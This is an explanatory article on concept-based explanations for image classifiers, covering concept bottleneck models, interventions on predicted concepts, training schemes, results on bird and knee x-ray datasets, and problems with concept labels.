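# Concept-based explanations for image classifiers without predefined concepts

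## How an image classifier decides and what a concept-based explanation adds

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as a list of bird species, kinds of room or grades of arthritis. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which return a class without giving reasons for it. A concept-based explanation gives reasons in terms of properties that a person can recognise, such as a black wing, a hooked beak or a bone spur. The best-known design, the concept bottleneck model, predicts these properties first and then predicts the class from them alone, so somebody has to list the properties beforehand and mark them in thousands of training pictures. Nobody has done that work for most image tasks, and a growing number of methods are designed to explain classifications without it.

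### From pixels to class probabilities

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the example used in Stanford's computer vision course CS231n (2025), has 3,072 numbers. The simplest classifier calculates a score for each class by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the products. Each class has its own set of weights. In an example from Batra's lecture slides, with four pixels and three classes, the dog score is 437.9 and the cat score is −96.8. This method does badly on real photographs because each weight belongs to a fixed position in the frame. If the dog is ten pixels further to the left, every weight is applied to the wrong pixel.

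Modern classifiers therefore perform a long computation before applying the weights. The part of the network that does this, the backbone, passes the image through many layers of learned filters to produce a feature vector, the list of numbers that represents the image. In ResNet-50, a common backbone, the last of these layers produces a 7 by 7 grid for an image of the usual input size, with 2,048 numbers at each position. The network then averages over the positions to get 2,048 numbers for the whole image, which discards most of the information about where anything was. Researchers rarely train a backbone from scratch. For *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) started with networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and adapted them to birds and knee x-rays.

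What remains is the classification head, usually a single linear layer. For each class it holds a weight vector w, as long as the feature vector z, and one further number b, the bias:

score = w · z + b

The dot product w · z multiplies each feature by its weight and sums the results. Suppose the backbone produces only two features and a photograph has z = (3, 4). A head for three birds might have weights (1, 0.5) and bias −1 for crow, weights (0, 1) and bias −1 for gull, and weights (0.5, 0) and bias 0.5 for wren. The scores are then 4 for crow, 3 for gull and 2 for wren.

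Softmax turns scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. For scores of 4, 3 and 2, the results are about 54.6, 20.1 and 7.4, which gives 67% for crow, 24% for gull and 9% for wren. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to all three would not change the probabilities.

Feature vectors can also be used to compare two pictures, usually by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the vectors. Cosine similarity is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on direction. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The earlier photograph at (3, 4) is at a distance of 5 from photograph A at (6, 8) and 1.41 from photograph B at (4, 3), so B is much closer.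 But A is the better match by cosine similarity, at 1 against 0.96. Any method that explains an image by its resemblance to something else must also choose between these measures.

### Weights without names

The crow score breaks down into 3 from the first feature, 2 from the second, and −1 from the bias. These numbers don't explain why the bird was called a crow unless we know what each feature responds to. Training favours features that together separate the classes, but it doesn't name them. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works, describes the usual feature vector as flat and unstructured, with all its information entangled. One feature may respond to several unrelated things, and one visible property may be spread over many features.

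Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tested how much people can learn about a model from such a head. They showed online workers five randomly chosen features that the head used for a class, each as a picture with its weight, without naming the class. The workers then picked which of three photographs best fitted the class. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that class. With an ordinary head, workers picked correctly in 35.6% of cases, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing.

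An ordinary ImageNet classifier is hard to interpret partly because its head uses all 2,048 features for every class. Wong and colleagues refitted the head with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, leaving only about 20 features per class. Accuracy on a standard ImageNet network fell from 74.0% to 72.2%, and people picked the right photograph 63.0% of the time when working with the sparse head. A short list of "top features" from an ordinary head is misleading because the features it leaves out also matter. The ordinary head's accuracy fell to 58.5% when it was restricted to its ten largest weights per class, and the features outside the top ten reached 55.2% without them. In the sparse head, the top ten gave 69.8% and the rest 10.8%.

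A shorter sum helps, but people were still wrong in more than a third of cases. They saw pictures of features without any words. For ImageNet, Wong and colleagues mainly present pictures from networks made robust to small adversarial changes, because pictures from ordinary networks are often hard to make out.

### Where the evidence is and what it is

Because a classifier's learned features have no names, the most familiar explanations refer to the pixels instead. A heat map, or saliency map, colours each part of the photograph by its influence on a class score. It shows which parts influenced the score, but not what about them mattered. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, presents two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. Rudin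 argues that heat maps tend to highlight edges, which are in the same place whichever class is being explained. According to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), heat maps for bird photographs usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, without showing whether the classifier relied on colour, texture or the shape of a body part.

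*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested with 50 people whether heat maps show what a network relies on. The networks had learned from photographs with a caption written into the picture, and participants judged from heat maps whether the caption or the rest of the image mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and felt very sure about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The study was small and covered two heat-map methods, both now old, but the choice of method remains a problem. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) used three heat-map methods to rank six bird classifiers by how much of the heat for a property fell on the right part of the bird. The average correlation between the three rankings was 0.16, where 1 would mean full agreement.

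*Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanations that show where a network is looking from those that show what it is seeing. A concept-based explanation of the crow might list "black wings" and "straight bill", each with the amount it added to the score. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of explanation by drawing a separate heat map for each concept, so the reader can see both the property and its location.

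### Concepts, concept sets and concept labels

Researchers use the word "concept" loosely. Poeta and colleagues quote a definition of it as "any abstraction, such as a colour, an object, or even an idea". They sort the concepts in the literature into four types: attributes that people define, clusters of similar samples that a network has learned, representative training images or parts of them, and phrases from a description of a class. A concept of any type, when it works, is a property of an image that a person can recognise and a model can use as evidence for a class.

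*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept mathematically as a function that assigns every image a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). This definition is broader than the everyday one because it includes, for example, a function that responds to some mixture of fur, fences and blue sky, even though nobody could name that property. Much of the trouble with automatically found concepts comes from the difference between these two definitions.

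A concept set is the list of concepts a model may use. A concept label records whether a given concept is present in a given image, and it can be assigned to each image separately or to a whole class at once. Koh and colleagues used knee x-rays that radiologists had labelled image by image. For birds, they applied the majority label to the whole species, so if more than half of the crow photographs were labelled "black wings", all of them were. A species-wide label is an assumption about each photograph, since the wings may not be visible in it.

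ImageNet and Places365, which sorts photographs of scenes into 365 kinds of place, are two of the image collections that recur in this research, and they are normally used with only class labels. The other four also have concept labels. The counts for the bird and knee collections come from Koh and colleagues, and those for the two collections of object parts come from Alshami and colleagues.

| Collection | Images | Classes | Concepts |
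|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) | 11,788 photographs | 200 bird species | 112 attributes such as wing colour, from an original 312 |
| Osteoarthritis Initiative | 36,369 data points (knee x-rays) | 4 grades of severity | 10 graded findings such as bone spurs |
| PartImageNet | 24,067 photographs | 158 kinds of object | 40 object parts |
| Pascal-Part, single-object subset | 4,737 photographs | 20 kinds of object | 89 object parts |

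### Explaining afterwards or predicting from the explanation

Some methods explain a classifier after it has been trained, without changing its predictions. Other models first compute concepts and then use them to compute the class, so the explanation is part of the calculation.

Rudin rejects the use of a separate explanation of a network for high-stakes decisions. If an explanation matched the network everywhere, the network would be unnecessary, so every separate explanation must be wrong for some images, and its user cannot tell which. For example, an explanation that agrees with the network on 90% of images is wrong about the other 10%. Even when the two give the same answer, the explanation may rely on different evidence.

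This argument applies most strongly when a second model imitates the whole classifier. Many concept methods instead extract concepts from the network's own features, but they have a similar problem. Kůr and colleagues point out that when a method rebuilds the feature vector from discovered concepts, the contributions it reports are to the prediction made from the rebuilt vector, which may differ from the classifier's original prediction.

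Koh and colleagues tested how well known concepts can be read from a finished network's features. They trained linear probes, small classifiers that try to recognise a concept from those features. On CUB, the probes got about 9% of concept labels wrong, against 3% for models that had learned the concepts from the start. On the knee x-rays, the typical error was 0.68 against 0.53, on a scale where 1 is one standard deviation. Even a good probe for bone spurs leaves it unclear how to change the features so that only the spur disappears, which makes it hard to check whether the spur affected the grade.

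Models that predict from their concepts allow this check, but they show only how the concepts lead to the prediction. Poeta and colleagues call them transparent "at least to some extent", since a deep network still computes the concepts from the pixels.

Researchers disagree about whether interpretable models must be less accurate. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, though most of the supporting cases use tables of meaningful measurements, such as criminal records or power-grid inspections. For images, Rudin makes the weaker claim that some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy. Knab and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off and trace it to the concept set. If the set leaves out something the task needs, a model confined to those concepts has to do worse.

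### Three meanings of "without predefined concepts"

Knab and colleagues distinguish the task of deciding which concepts a model should use and what they mean from the task of connecting each concept to patterns in actual images. Either task can be done without people, and authors who say they need no predefined concepts may mean any of three situations.

In the mildest sense of "without predefined concepts", there is a list of concepts, perhaps written by experts, but no person labels which of them appear in each photograph. *Clarity* (2026) describes such labeling as very strenuous and often open to interpretation. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which places images and texts in one space, does the labeling instead. The similarity between a photograph and the phrase "black wings" serves as the score for that concept.

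A language model can also write the list of concepts instead of a person. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) prompts a language model for phrases about each class, merges the answers, and drops any phrase that is longer than 30 characters or has a cosine similarity above 0.9 to one already kept. These concepts are still predefined, because the list is complete before the classifier exists. The scores usually come from CLIP here too, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that they are only as reliable as CLIP, which may not reflect what a particular image contains.

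In the strictest sense, "without predefined concepts" means that there is no fixed list of concepts. In some methods, an algorithm looks for recurring patterns in the features, and a person or a language model then tries to name them. Other methods do not use names. They compare the new image with learned image parts, or with whole labelled photographs whose labels they average, weighted by similarity (kernel regression). The usual terms do not distinguish these cases. Alshami and colleagues, for instance, use "unsupervised" both for models that get their list from a language model and for models that discover their concepts.

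## Predicting through labelled concepts: the concept bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model requires a fixed list of concepts and a label for each concept in every training image, requirements that the methods just described try to avoid. In return, its user can read the concepts behind a prediction, change one and see whether the class changes.

The idea of predicting through labelled concepts predates the name "concept bottleneck model". Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009), in *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, wanted recognition systems to describe objects as well as name them, so that a system could report an unfamiliar object as "hairy and four-legged" instead of just "unknown". Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used attributes to recognise animals without any training pictures of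 them. Their system learned attributes such as colour and shape from other pictures, and recognised each new animal from a human description of its attributes. They collected over 30,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and took the descriptions from an existing table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with each kind.

Networks that predict the class directly from pixels soon became more accurate than these systems, and Koh and colleagues write that this created the impression of a trade-off between accuracy and the use of concepts. Their 2020 paper returned to the old design with modern backbones and added a new test of what happens when a person corrects the predicted concepts.

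### From image to concepts to class

Each training example is a triple (x, c, y), where x is an image, y is its class, and c is a list of k concept labels, such as 1 for "black wings" and 0 for "webbed feet". The model's concept predictor g turns the image into k concept values, and its class predictor f turns those values into a class. The prediction is f(g(x)), so f never receives the image itself.

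Almost any image classifier can become a concept bottleneck model. Koh and colleagues resize one layer of the network to k units and add a training penalty that pushes each unit to match one of the concepts. For birds, g was Inception-v3 and f was a single linear layer over 112 concepts. For knee x-rays, g was a ResNet-18 and f was a small three-layer network over ten concepts. People supply concept labels only for training, and afterwards the model predicts the concepts itself.

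Suppose that a bird model has three concepts and three classes, and that the photograph shows a crow whose wings shine in the sun. The concept predictor gives "black wings" a probability of only 0.3. With invented weights, the calculation looks like this:

| | Black wings | Webbed feet | Straight bill | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | | |
| Weights for crow | 4 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 1.30 |
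| Weights for gull | −2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.60 |
| Weights for wren | −2 | −2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 |

The crow score, for example, is 4 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.3. Softmax turns the three scores into probabilities of 51% for gull, 38% for crow and 11% for wren, so the model predicts gull.

A user who can see that the wings are black changes that concept's value from 0.3 to 1. The concept predictor does not run again, and the other two concept values stay the same. The crow score rises by 4 × 0.7 to 4.1, while the gull score falls by 2 × 0.7 to 0.2 and the wren score falls to −1.35. The model now gives crow a probability of 98%. Replacing a predicted concept value and recomputing the class is called an intervention.

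This example uses a soft bottleneck, which passes on the concept probabilities as they are. A hard bottleneck passes on only a yes or no for each concept. If the original values were rounded to 0, 0 and 1, the scores would be 1 for crow, 1 for gull and 1.5 for wren, and the model would predict wren. Rounding discards the information that two of the probabilities were close to 0.5, but it also makes it harder for the model to pass unlabelled information through the concept values, which is known as leakage.

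On real birds, the list of contributions is longer and absent concepts matter a lot. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* includes a breakdown for a photograph of a rose-breasted grosbeak. Each concept's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its probability in this image and its average probability in the training images. The two largest contributions come from the absence of a solid pattern on the belly and on the breast, so a display that listed only the concepts present in the bird would omit them.

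### What a corrected concept shows

An intervention can correct a mistake, as with the crow, or answer a question about the model. In the example, the prediction changes from gull to crow once the value for "black wings" exceeds 0.35, so the model would have predicted a crow if it had given black wings a value of 0.5. This claim is exact because the model computes its prediction from the concept values by simple arithmetic. The intervention also shows how close the decision was and that changing this one concept was enough to change it.

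The statement describes a value inside the model, not the bird. Painting a gull's wings black would not make it a crow, but it might well change the prediction. Koh and colleagues give the example of arthritis. Swelling may accompany severe arthritis without causing it, so giving a patient a swollen knee would not give them arthritis. A model can still use swelling as evidence, and correcting a wrong value for swelling can improve its prediction.

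Changing a concept value is also different from changing the image. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes the two with the example of a detector that wrongly reports dots on unmarked skin. A user can set the value for "dots" to 0, or edit an image to add or remove dots. Changing the value tests only the class predictor, while editing the image also tests the concept predictor and may change its other outputs.

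An intervention therefore cannot show whether the model computed "black wings" from the wings. This matters for corrections, according to Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. If the score for "curved beak" follows other signs of the species, the class predictor learns to treat that score as evidence for the species. A person who looks at the beak and corrects the score then enters a value with a different meaning from the one the class predictor learned.

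### Three ways to train the two parts

Training adjusts a network to reduce a loss, a number that is larger the worse the predictions are. Concept bottleneck models have a class loss L_Y and a concept loss L_C. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them, each summed over all training images:

- Independent training fits g to minimise L_C(g(x), c) and, separately, fits f to minimise L_Y(f(c), y). The class predictor sees only the true concept labels.
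- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fixes it and fits f to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y). The class predictor sees the predicted concepts, including their errors.
- Joint training fits both at once to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c), where L_C is added up over the concepts.

The weight λ sets how much errors in predicting the concepts count during joint training. As λ approaches zero, joint training turns into ordinary training, in which the k units can represent anything that helps to predict the class. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

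A common loss for classification is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Before the correction, the model gave the crow photograph a 38% probability of being a crow, so the class loss is 0.97. If the true labels are black wings, no webbed feet and a straight bill, the three concept losses are 1.20, 0.51 and 0.11, or 1.82 in total. With λ = 1, the concepts make up about two thirds of the joint loss. With λ = 0.01, they make up less than 2%, so training is unlikely to correct the value for black wings if some other change improves the class prediction more.

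The right value for λ depends on the task, because the scale of the losses varies between tasks. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the best class accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high: 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds.

### Accuracy of the original models

The results from 2020 are still the usual starting point for comparisons. For knees, the table gives the root mean square error (RMSE), which measures the typical distance between the predicted and true grades on a scale from 0 to 3. For birds, it gives the share of photographs that the model assigned to the wrong species. The last column comes from a test with changed backgrounds. The standard model has the same layers but trains without concept labels.

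| Model | Knee RMSE | Bird error | Bird error, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.482 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.496 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.482 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.627 |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the knee task, where two of the three versions did slightly better than the standard model, but it reduced accuracy on the bird task. Joint training recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it is the only scheme in which the class loss can alter the concepts.

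Two other models help explain the gap on birds. A standard network without the narrow layer had an error of 0.173, almost the same as with it, so the narrow layer did not cause the gap. A network that learned to predict the concepts as a side task, without having to base the class on them, had an error of only 0.162. The concept labels therefore helped with learning to recognise birds, and accuracy fell only when the network had to predict the class from the concepts alone. However, the side-task network does not allow interventions, because changing one of its concepts has no effect on the class.

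Koh and colleagues also worked out a simplified case in which a bottleneck should help. They assumed that the concepts are linear functions of the input and that the target is a linear function of the concepts, with random noise added at each step. They then compared an independent bottleneck with ordinary regression from the input to the target as the number of training examples grows. The excess error is the part that better training could remove. Its ratio between the two models is bounded:

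excess error with bottleneck / excess error without ≤ ((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input values, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the target and in the concepts. With k = 10, d = 1,000, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error. Having few, cleanly labelled concepts therefore favours the bottleneck. Real images and deep networks do not meet the assumptions, so the formula is only a guide.

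Later accuracy figures for the same design vary widely, so a difference of a few points between two papers may have little to do with their concepts. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) reports 79.8% on CUB for a model with a linear class predictor, close to the 80.1% of the original joint model. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists 69.87% for sequential and 70.38% for independent training, compared with about 76% for both in 2020. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports 67.3% for a hard bottleneck with the smaller ResNet-18 as backbone.

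### Birds on the wrong background

A classifier may learn that gulls appear in front of water and then fail on a gull in a car park. Koh and colleagues tested this with TravelingBirds, a dataset they made by cutting each CUB bird out of its photograph and pasting it onto a new scene. During training, each species had its own randomly chosen kind of scene, such as a forest path for the black-billed cuckoo. For the test, they shuffled the scenes, so the cuckoo appeared in a coffee shop.

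The standard model misclassified 62.7% of these photographs, while the joint and independent bottlenecks each misclassified 48.2%. The bottlenecks did better because species share concepts. Each species had one kind of background in training, so a model could identify the species from the background alone. But a concept such as black wings occurs in many species and therefore appeared against many backgrounds, which made the background a poor clue to the concept.

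The protection was only partial. The independent model's concept error rose from 3.4% on the original photographs to 7.2%, and its class error rose from 24% to 48%. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect every set of concepts to make a model more robust. If all the black-winged birds had been photographed at sea, predictions of "black wings" would have been as unreliable as predictions of the species.

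### Correcting knees, and when correction backfires

To measure how much interventions help, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the labels from the data set, as if an expert had supplied them. For the knee x-rays, they corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had helped most on a separate set of x-rays. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

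This is a large gain, and most of the labels came from a single radiologist, so one doctor working with the model might do better than either alone. Koh and colleagues say that only a study with doctors could establish this. The task also suits the method unusually well, because radiologists use these findings to decide the grade. Some of the labels also depended on the grade. Radiologists had not recorded findings such as bone spurs for patients who had never reached grade 2 on the original scale, so the researchers filled in zeros. A zero in the "true" labels may therefore carry information about the grade that nobody read from the x-ray.

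Independent training gave slightly worse predictions before correction but the lowest error once all ten concepts had been replaced with their true labels. Its class predictor had learned from true labels, so full correction gives it the kind of input it was trained on. Before correction, it must work with predicted values that it never saw in training. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats sequential training as a compromise.

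In the sequential and joint models, the class predictor adapts to the concept predictor's typical outputs. If g rarely gives a crow more than 0.6 for black wings, f learns to treat 0.6 as strong evidence, and a corrected value of 1 lies outside the range it was trained on. In the joint model, the class loss can also change what the concept values represent. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found evidence of this in joint models with a single concept, which had learned more about the class than the concept could provide.

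When λ is too small, correcting the concepts can make predictions worse. Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with λ = 0.01, and its error rose slightly when they inserted the true concepts. Its units were named after clinical findings but had drifted away from them during training. If the unit for bone spurs had come to represent general severity, for example, a severe case without spurs would have a high value there, and "correcting" it to zero would remove the information that the grade depended on.

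Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, confirmed that corrections generally work best after independent training. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images with expert labels, corrections increased the average error of the sequential and joint models, whichever concepts the researchers chose to correct. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem in soft joint models, whose accuracy dipped partway through a series of random corrections.

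A model's accuracy on the concepts does not determine how much it benefits from corrections to them. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer class predictor for knees with a linear one, the model was about as accurate as before but benefited less from corrections. They could not explain why. The smaller benefit is a drawback for anyone who wants a linear class predictor because its weights are easy to read.

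### Why the bird corrections look too good

Correcting a concept takes an extra step in the sequential and joint bird models because f receives logits, the unbounded numbers that g produces before they become probabilities. No logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 1, so Koh and colleagues replaced the logit with its 95th percentile in the training data to mark a concept as present, or its 5th percentile to mark it as absent. A joint model that passed probabilities to f responded better to corrections, but its error before any correction was 0.224, compared with 0.199 for the joint model that passed logits. The researchers also corrected related concepts together, assuming that a person asked about the wing would name its colour rather than answer yes or no for each colour.

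Accuracy improved substantially after several groups of corrections, but the simulated expert who made them never erred. Its answers also came from the species-wide labels, so it gave the same answers for every crow, whatever the photograph showed. Saralajew and colleagues point out that each species has a unique row of labels, so entering the complete row amounts to entering the name of the species. Consistent with this, Shin and colleagues found that correcting every concept reduces the error on CUB to 0%, whereas about 29% remains on SkinCon.

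A person looking at the photograph would often give answers that differ from the species-wide labels. According to Saralajew and colleagues, these labels agree with the labels for individual photographs in only about 82% of cases. Shin and colleagues describe the black tern, which has black underparts in most CUB photographs and white ones in some. If a person truthfully corrects the underpart colour to "white" for a tern with white underparts, the correction can lead the model to the wrong species. Entering "black" would help the model, even though it is false for that bird.

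Hidden body parts cause another difficulty. Koh and colleagues write in their main text that they corrected only visible concepts, but in their appendix that they set hidden concepts to 0. Setting them to 0 is harmful because it treats a hidden black wing, for example, as a wing that isn't black. Shin and colleagues tried this on photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly. Corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its starting value.

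Such problems rarely appear in published results because, as Alshami and colleagues observe, researchers usually test interventions in idealised settings where they correct every concept to its true value.

### Choosing what to correct

An expert will not check 112 concepts for every photograph, so the order in which concepts are checked matters. Shin and colleagues compared several rules for choosing the next concept on CUB. Halving the error took 43 corrections when concepts were chosen at random, but only 12 when the next concept was always the one with a probability closest to 0.5. In the crow example, this rule would select "webbed feet", at 0.4, before "black wings", at 0.3. Setting "webbed feet" to 0 gives scores of 2.1 for crow, 0.4 for gull and 0.85 for wren, so this correction would also have been enough to give crow the highest score.

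Shen and colleagues train small decision trees to imitate the class predictor and use them to choose combinations of up to three concepts to check. In one example, the model wrongly predicts "long legs", perhaps because long-legged birds often stand in water, and checking two suggested concepts leads to the right species. On TravelingBirds, the trees needed seven such checks to reach the accuracy that the linear model reached after 30.

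A standard model also doesn't use a correction to one concept to update the others. If a user confirms that a bird has a black crown, its throat is probably black too, but the model doesn't change its prediction for the throat. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* addresses this with a model that learns typical combinations of concepts, called latent classes, and estimates how likely each one is for a given image. When a user corrects a concept, the model multiplies the probability of each combination by how well it fits the corrected value, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Combinations with black crowns become more likely, which raises the probability of a black throat.

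After five corrections on CUB, this model reached 96.9% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for an ordinary hard bottleneck. The corrections again used species-wide labels, which are more informative than what a person could see. Averaged over the whole series of corrections, the model's accuracy was 99.3% on CUB but 51.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes with concept labels from CLIP. The backbone for CIFAR-100 was also much smaller, so the labels may not account for all of the difference.

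### People instead of simulated experts

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested how much these models help real users. In their bird study, 342 people had to tell two sparrow species apart with help from a model that used six concepts and correctly classified 80% of the photographs shown. The researchers picked photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand.

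People without help were right 73% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answer reached 79%, those who also saw its concepts 82%, and those who could change the concepts 83%. The last two groups did significantly better than people without help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the answer. Participants mostly used the corrections as intended, changing 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones.

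About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. The others had an accuracy of 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone. This may be because more motivated people were more willing to interact, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation fully explains the result, because leaving out inactive participants made no such difference in a parallel study of fraudulent emails. The email concepts, such as "time pressure", were more open to interpretation, and changing them did not improve accuracy.

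People also use interventions to find out how a model works. In the expert study of *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), about half of the participants' changes to concepts corrected errors, and the rest were made for other reasons. Participants made fewer changes over time, possibly because they had learned how the model would respond. They had to learn this by trial and error, which may not be practical for every user.

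## Why a usable concept set is hard to obtain for images

The sparrow study used six concepts, and the researchers checked every label by hand. Researchers rarely check larger image collections that carefully. People have to agree on words for what they see and then apply them to thousands of pictures. If the words are vague, the labels are careless, or the list of concepts is too short, a model can predict the labels almost perfectly and still have concept values that don't mean what their names suggest.

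### Properties without agreed names

In a table of patient data, the column headings, such as age or blood pressure, already name the concepts. A photograph has no such headings, so someone has to decide which patterns across thousands of pixels count as concepts and name them with words that other people will use in the same way.

Annotators can disagree even about colour words. Koh and colleagues report that in CUB, some annotators described a species' belly as red and others as "rufous", a reddish brown. Both groups may have looked carefully but drawn the line between the two colours in different places. Other differences have no everyday word, such as the slightly different head shapes of two similar sparrows.

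Some fields already have a standard set of concepts. Radiologists, for example, grade arthritis in knee x-rays using a standard list of findings that predates concept bottleneck models. For tasks without such a standard, Koh and colleagues point to earlier work in which crowdworkers compared pairs of examples and suggested properties that distinguished them, for instance to recognise the artist of a painting. Someone still has to label every image with the resulting concepts.

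### The amount of labelling

CUB has 11,788 photographs and 312 attributes, so labeling every attribute in every photograph requires about 3.7 million labels. At an assumed two seconds per label, this would take about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. Each label came from a single crowdworker who was not an expert on birds. Koh and colleagues then kept only the 112 attributes that belonged to at least ten species, discarding nearly two thirds of the labels.

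Medical images need specialists to label them, and specialists are scarcer than ordinary annotators. In the Osteoarthritis Initiative, two radiologists graded each knee x-ray. If they disagreed about whether the knee had reached the threshold for arthritis or had changed between visits, a third radiologist read the x-ray, and if the third agreed with neither, all three met to reach a consensus. Two readers also assessed joint space narrowing, but only one assessed each of the other findings, so the labels that a bottleneck model depends on were checked less than the grade it predicts.

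The x-rays came with 18 findings, of which Koh and colleagues used ten. Each of the other eight, which included cysts, was absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays, and the models could not learn them from so few examples. Including them also made the predicted grades worse. Rare findings take a lot of work to label, because if one knee in a hundred has a cyst, a radiologist has to read about a hundred x-rays to find one positive example.

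### One list for a whole species

Koh and colleagues used a majority vote on CUB to give all birds of a species the same labels. This settles disagreements such as whether a colour is red or rufous, but it also removes real differences between images. A crow's wings are labelled black even when they are hidden, and a brown female gets the colours of a bright male if most photographs show males. Koh and colleagues regard the approximation as mostly true for CUB, with exceptions for hidden parts and for differences of sex and age.

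In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) compared species-level attribute lists with the labels of individual photographs. For 17 attributes, only 57.5% of the photographs of species listed as having the attribute were individually labelled as having it. Agreement over all 112 attributes is higher, at about 82%, probably because most attributes are absent from most birds and annotators seldom mark a colour that isn't there.

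Because every bird of a species has the same concept labels, a model could also predict them just by identifying the species, without detecting the concepts in the image. Suppose that it identifies 80% of birds correctly and confuses the rest with species whose labels differ in 15% of the concepts. It would then get 0.2 × 0.15, or 3%, of the concept labels wrong. The joint model of Koh and colleagues identified 80.1% of birds correctly and got 3.1% of the concept labels wrong. The 15% is an assumption, so the match doesn't prove that the model worked this way, but high concept accuracy on CUB can't rule it out.

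### A blue jay with a yellow crown

Bader and colleagues needed birds with features unusual for their species to test whether models detect concepts in the image or infer them from the species. Given a blue jay with a yellow crown, a model that examines the crown should predict a yellow crown, while a model that recognises the species and fills in its usual concepts will still predict a blue one.

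No blue jay has a yellow crown, and an image generator asked for one tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. Such generators start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. To get the yellow crown, Bader and colleagues generated two pictures in parallel, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. In the early steps they averaged the noise estimates for the two pictures wherever these were similar, which steered the blue jay picture towards a yellow crown. They then gradually let the two pictures develop separately. An automatic checker selected the best 50 of 500 pictures for each combination, and people inspected samples. The set has 38,400 pictures covering 33 species and 768 combinations of a species with a new attribute.

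The first two columns of results below are for these pictures. The last column gives accuracy on all 112 concepts in the ordinary CUB test photographs. The figure for people in that column is the 82.5% agreement between individual labels and species-wide ones.

| | Reports the new attribute | Stops reporting the old one | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
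| Joint bottleneck | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
| Independent, labels per photograph | 32.8% | 73.6% | 85.3% |
| Joint, labels per photograph | 27.1% | 67.1% | 86.0% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% |

The best model was the concept embedding model, which represents each concept as a vector instead of a single number. Bader and colleagues stress that even its 45.7% is below the 50% expected from guessing. This is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because a model that predicts "absent" for nearly everything will do badly in the first column and well in the second. One version they tested, which learned each concept separately, found 0.39% of the new attributes and never reported an old one.

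The second column is stronger evidence of memorising. The independent and joint models still reported the old attribute in almost half of the pictures, although it was no longer there. A habit of answering "absent" would have produced the opposite result. The pictures are synthetic, which may have confused the models, but people had little difficulty with them.

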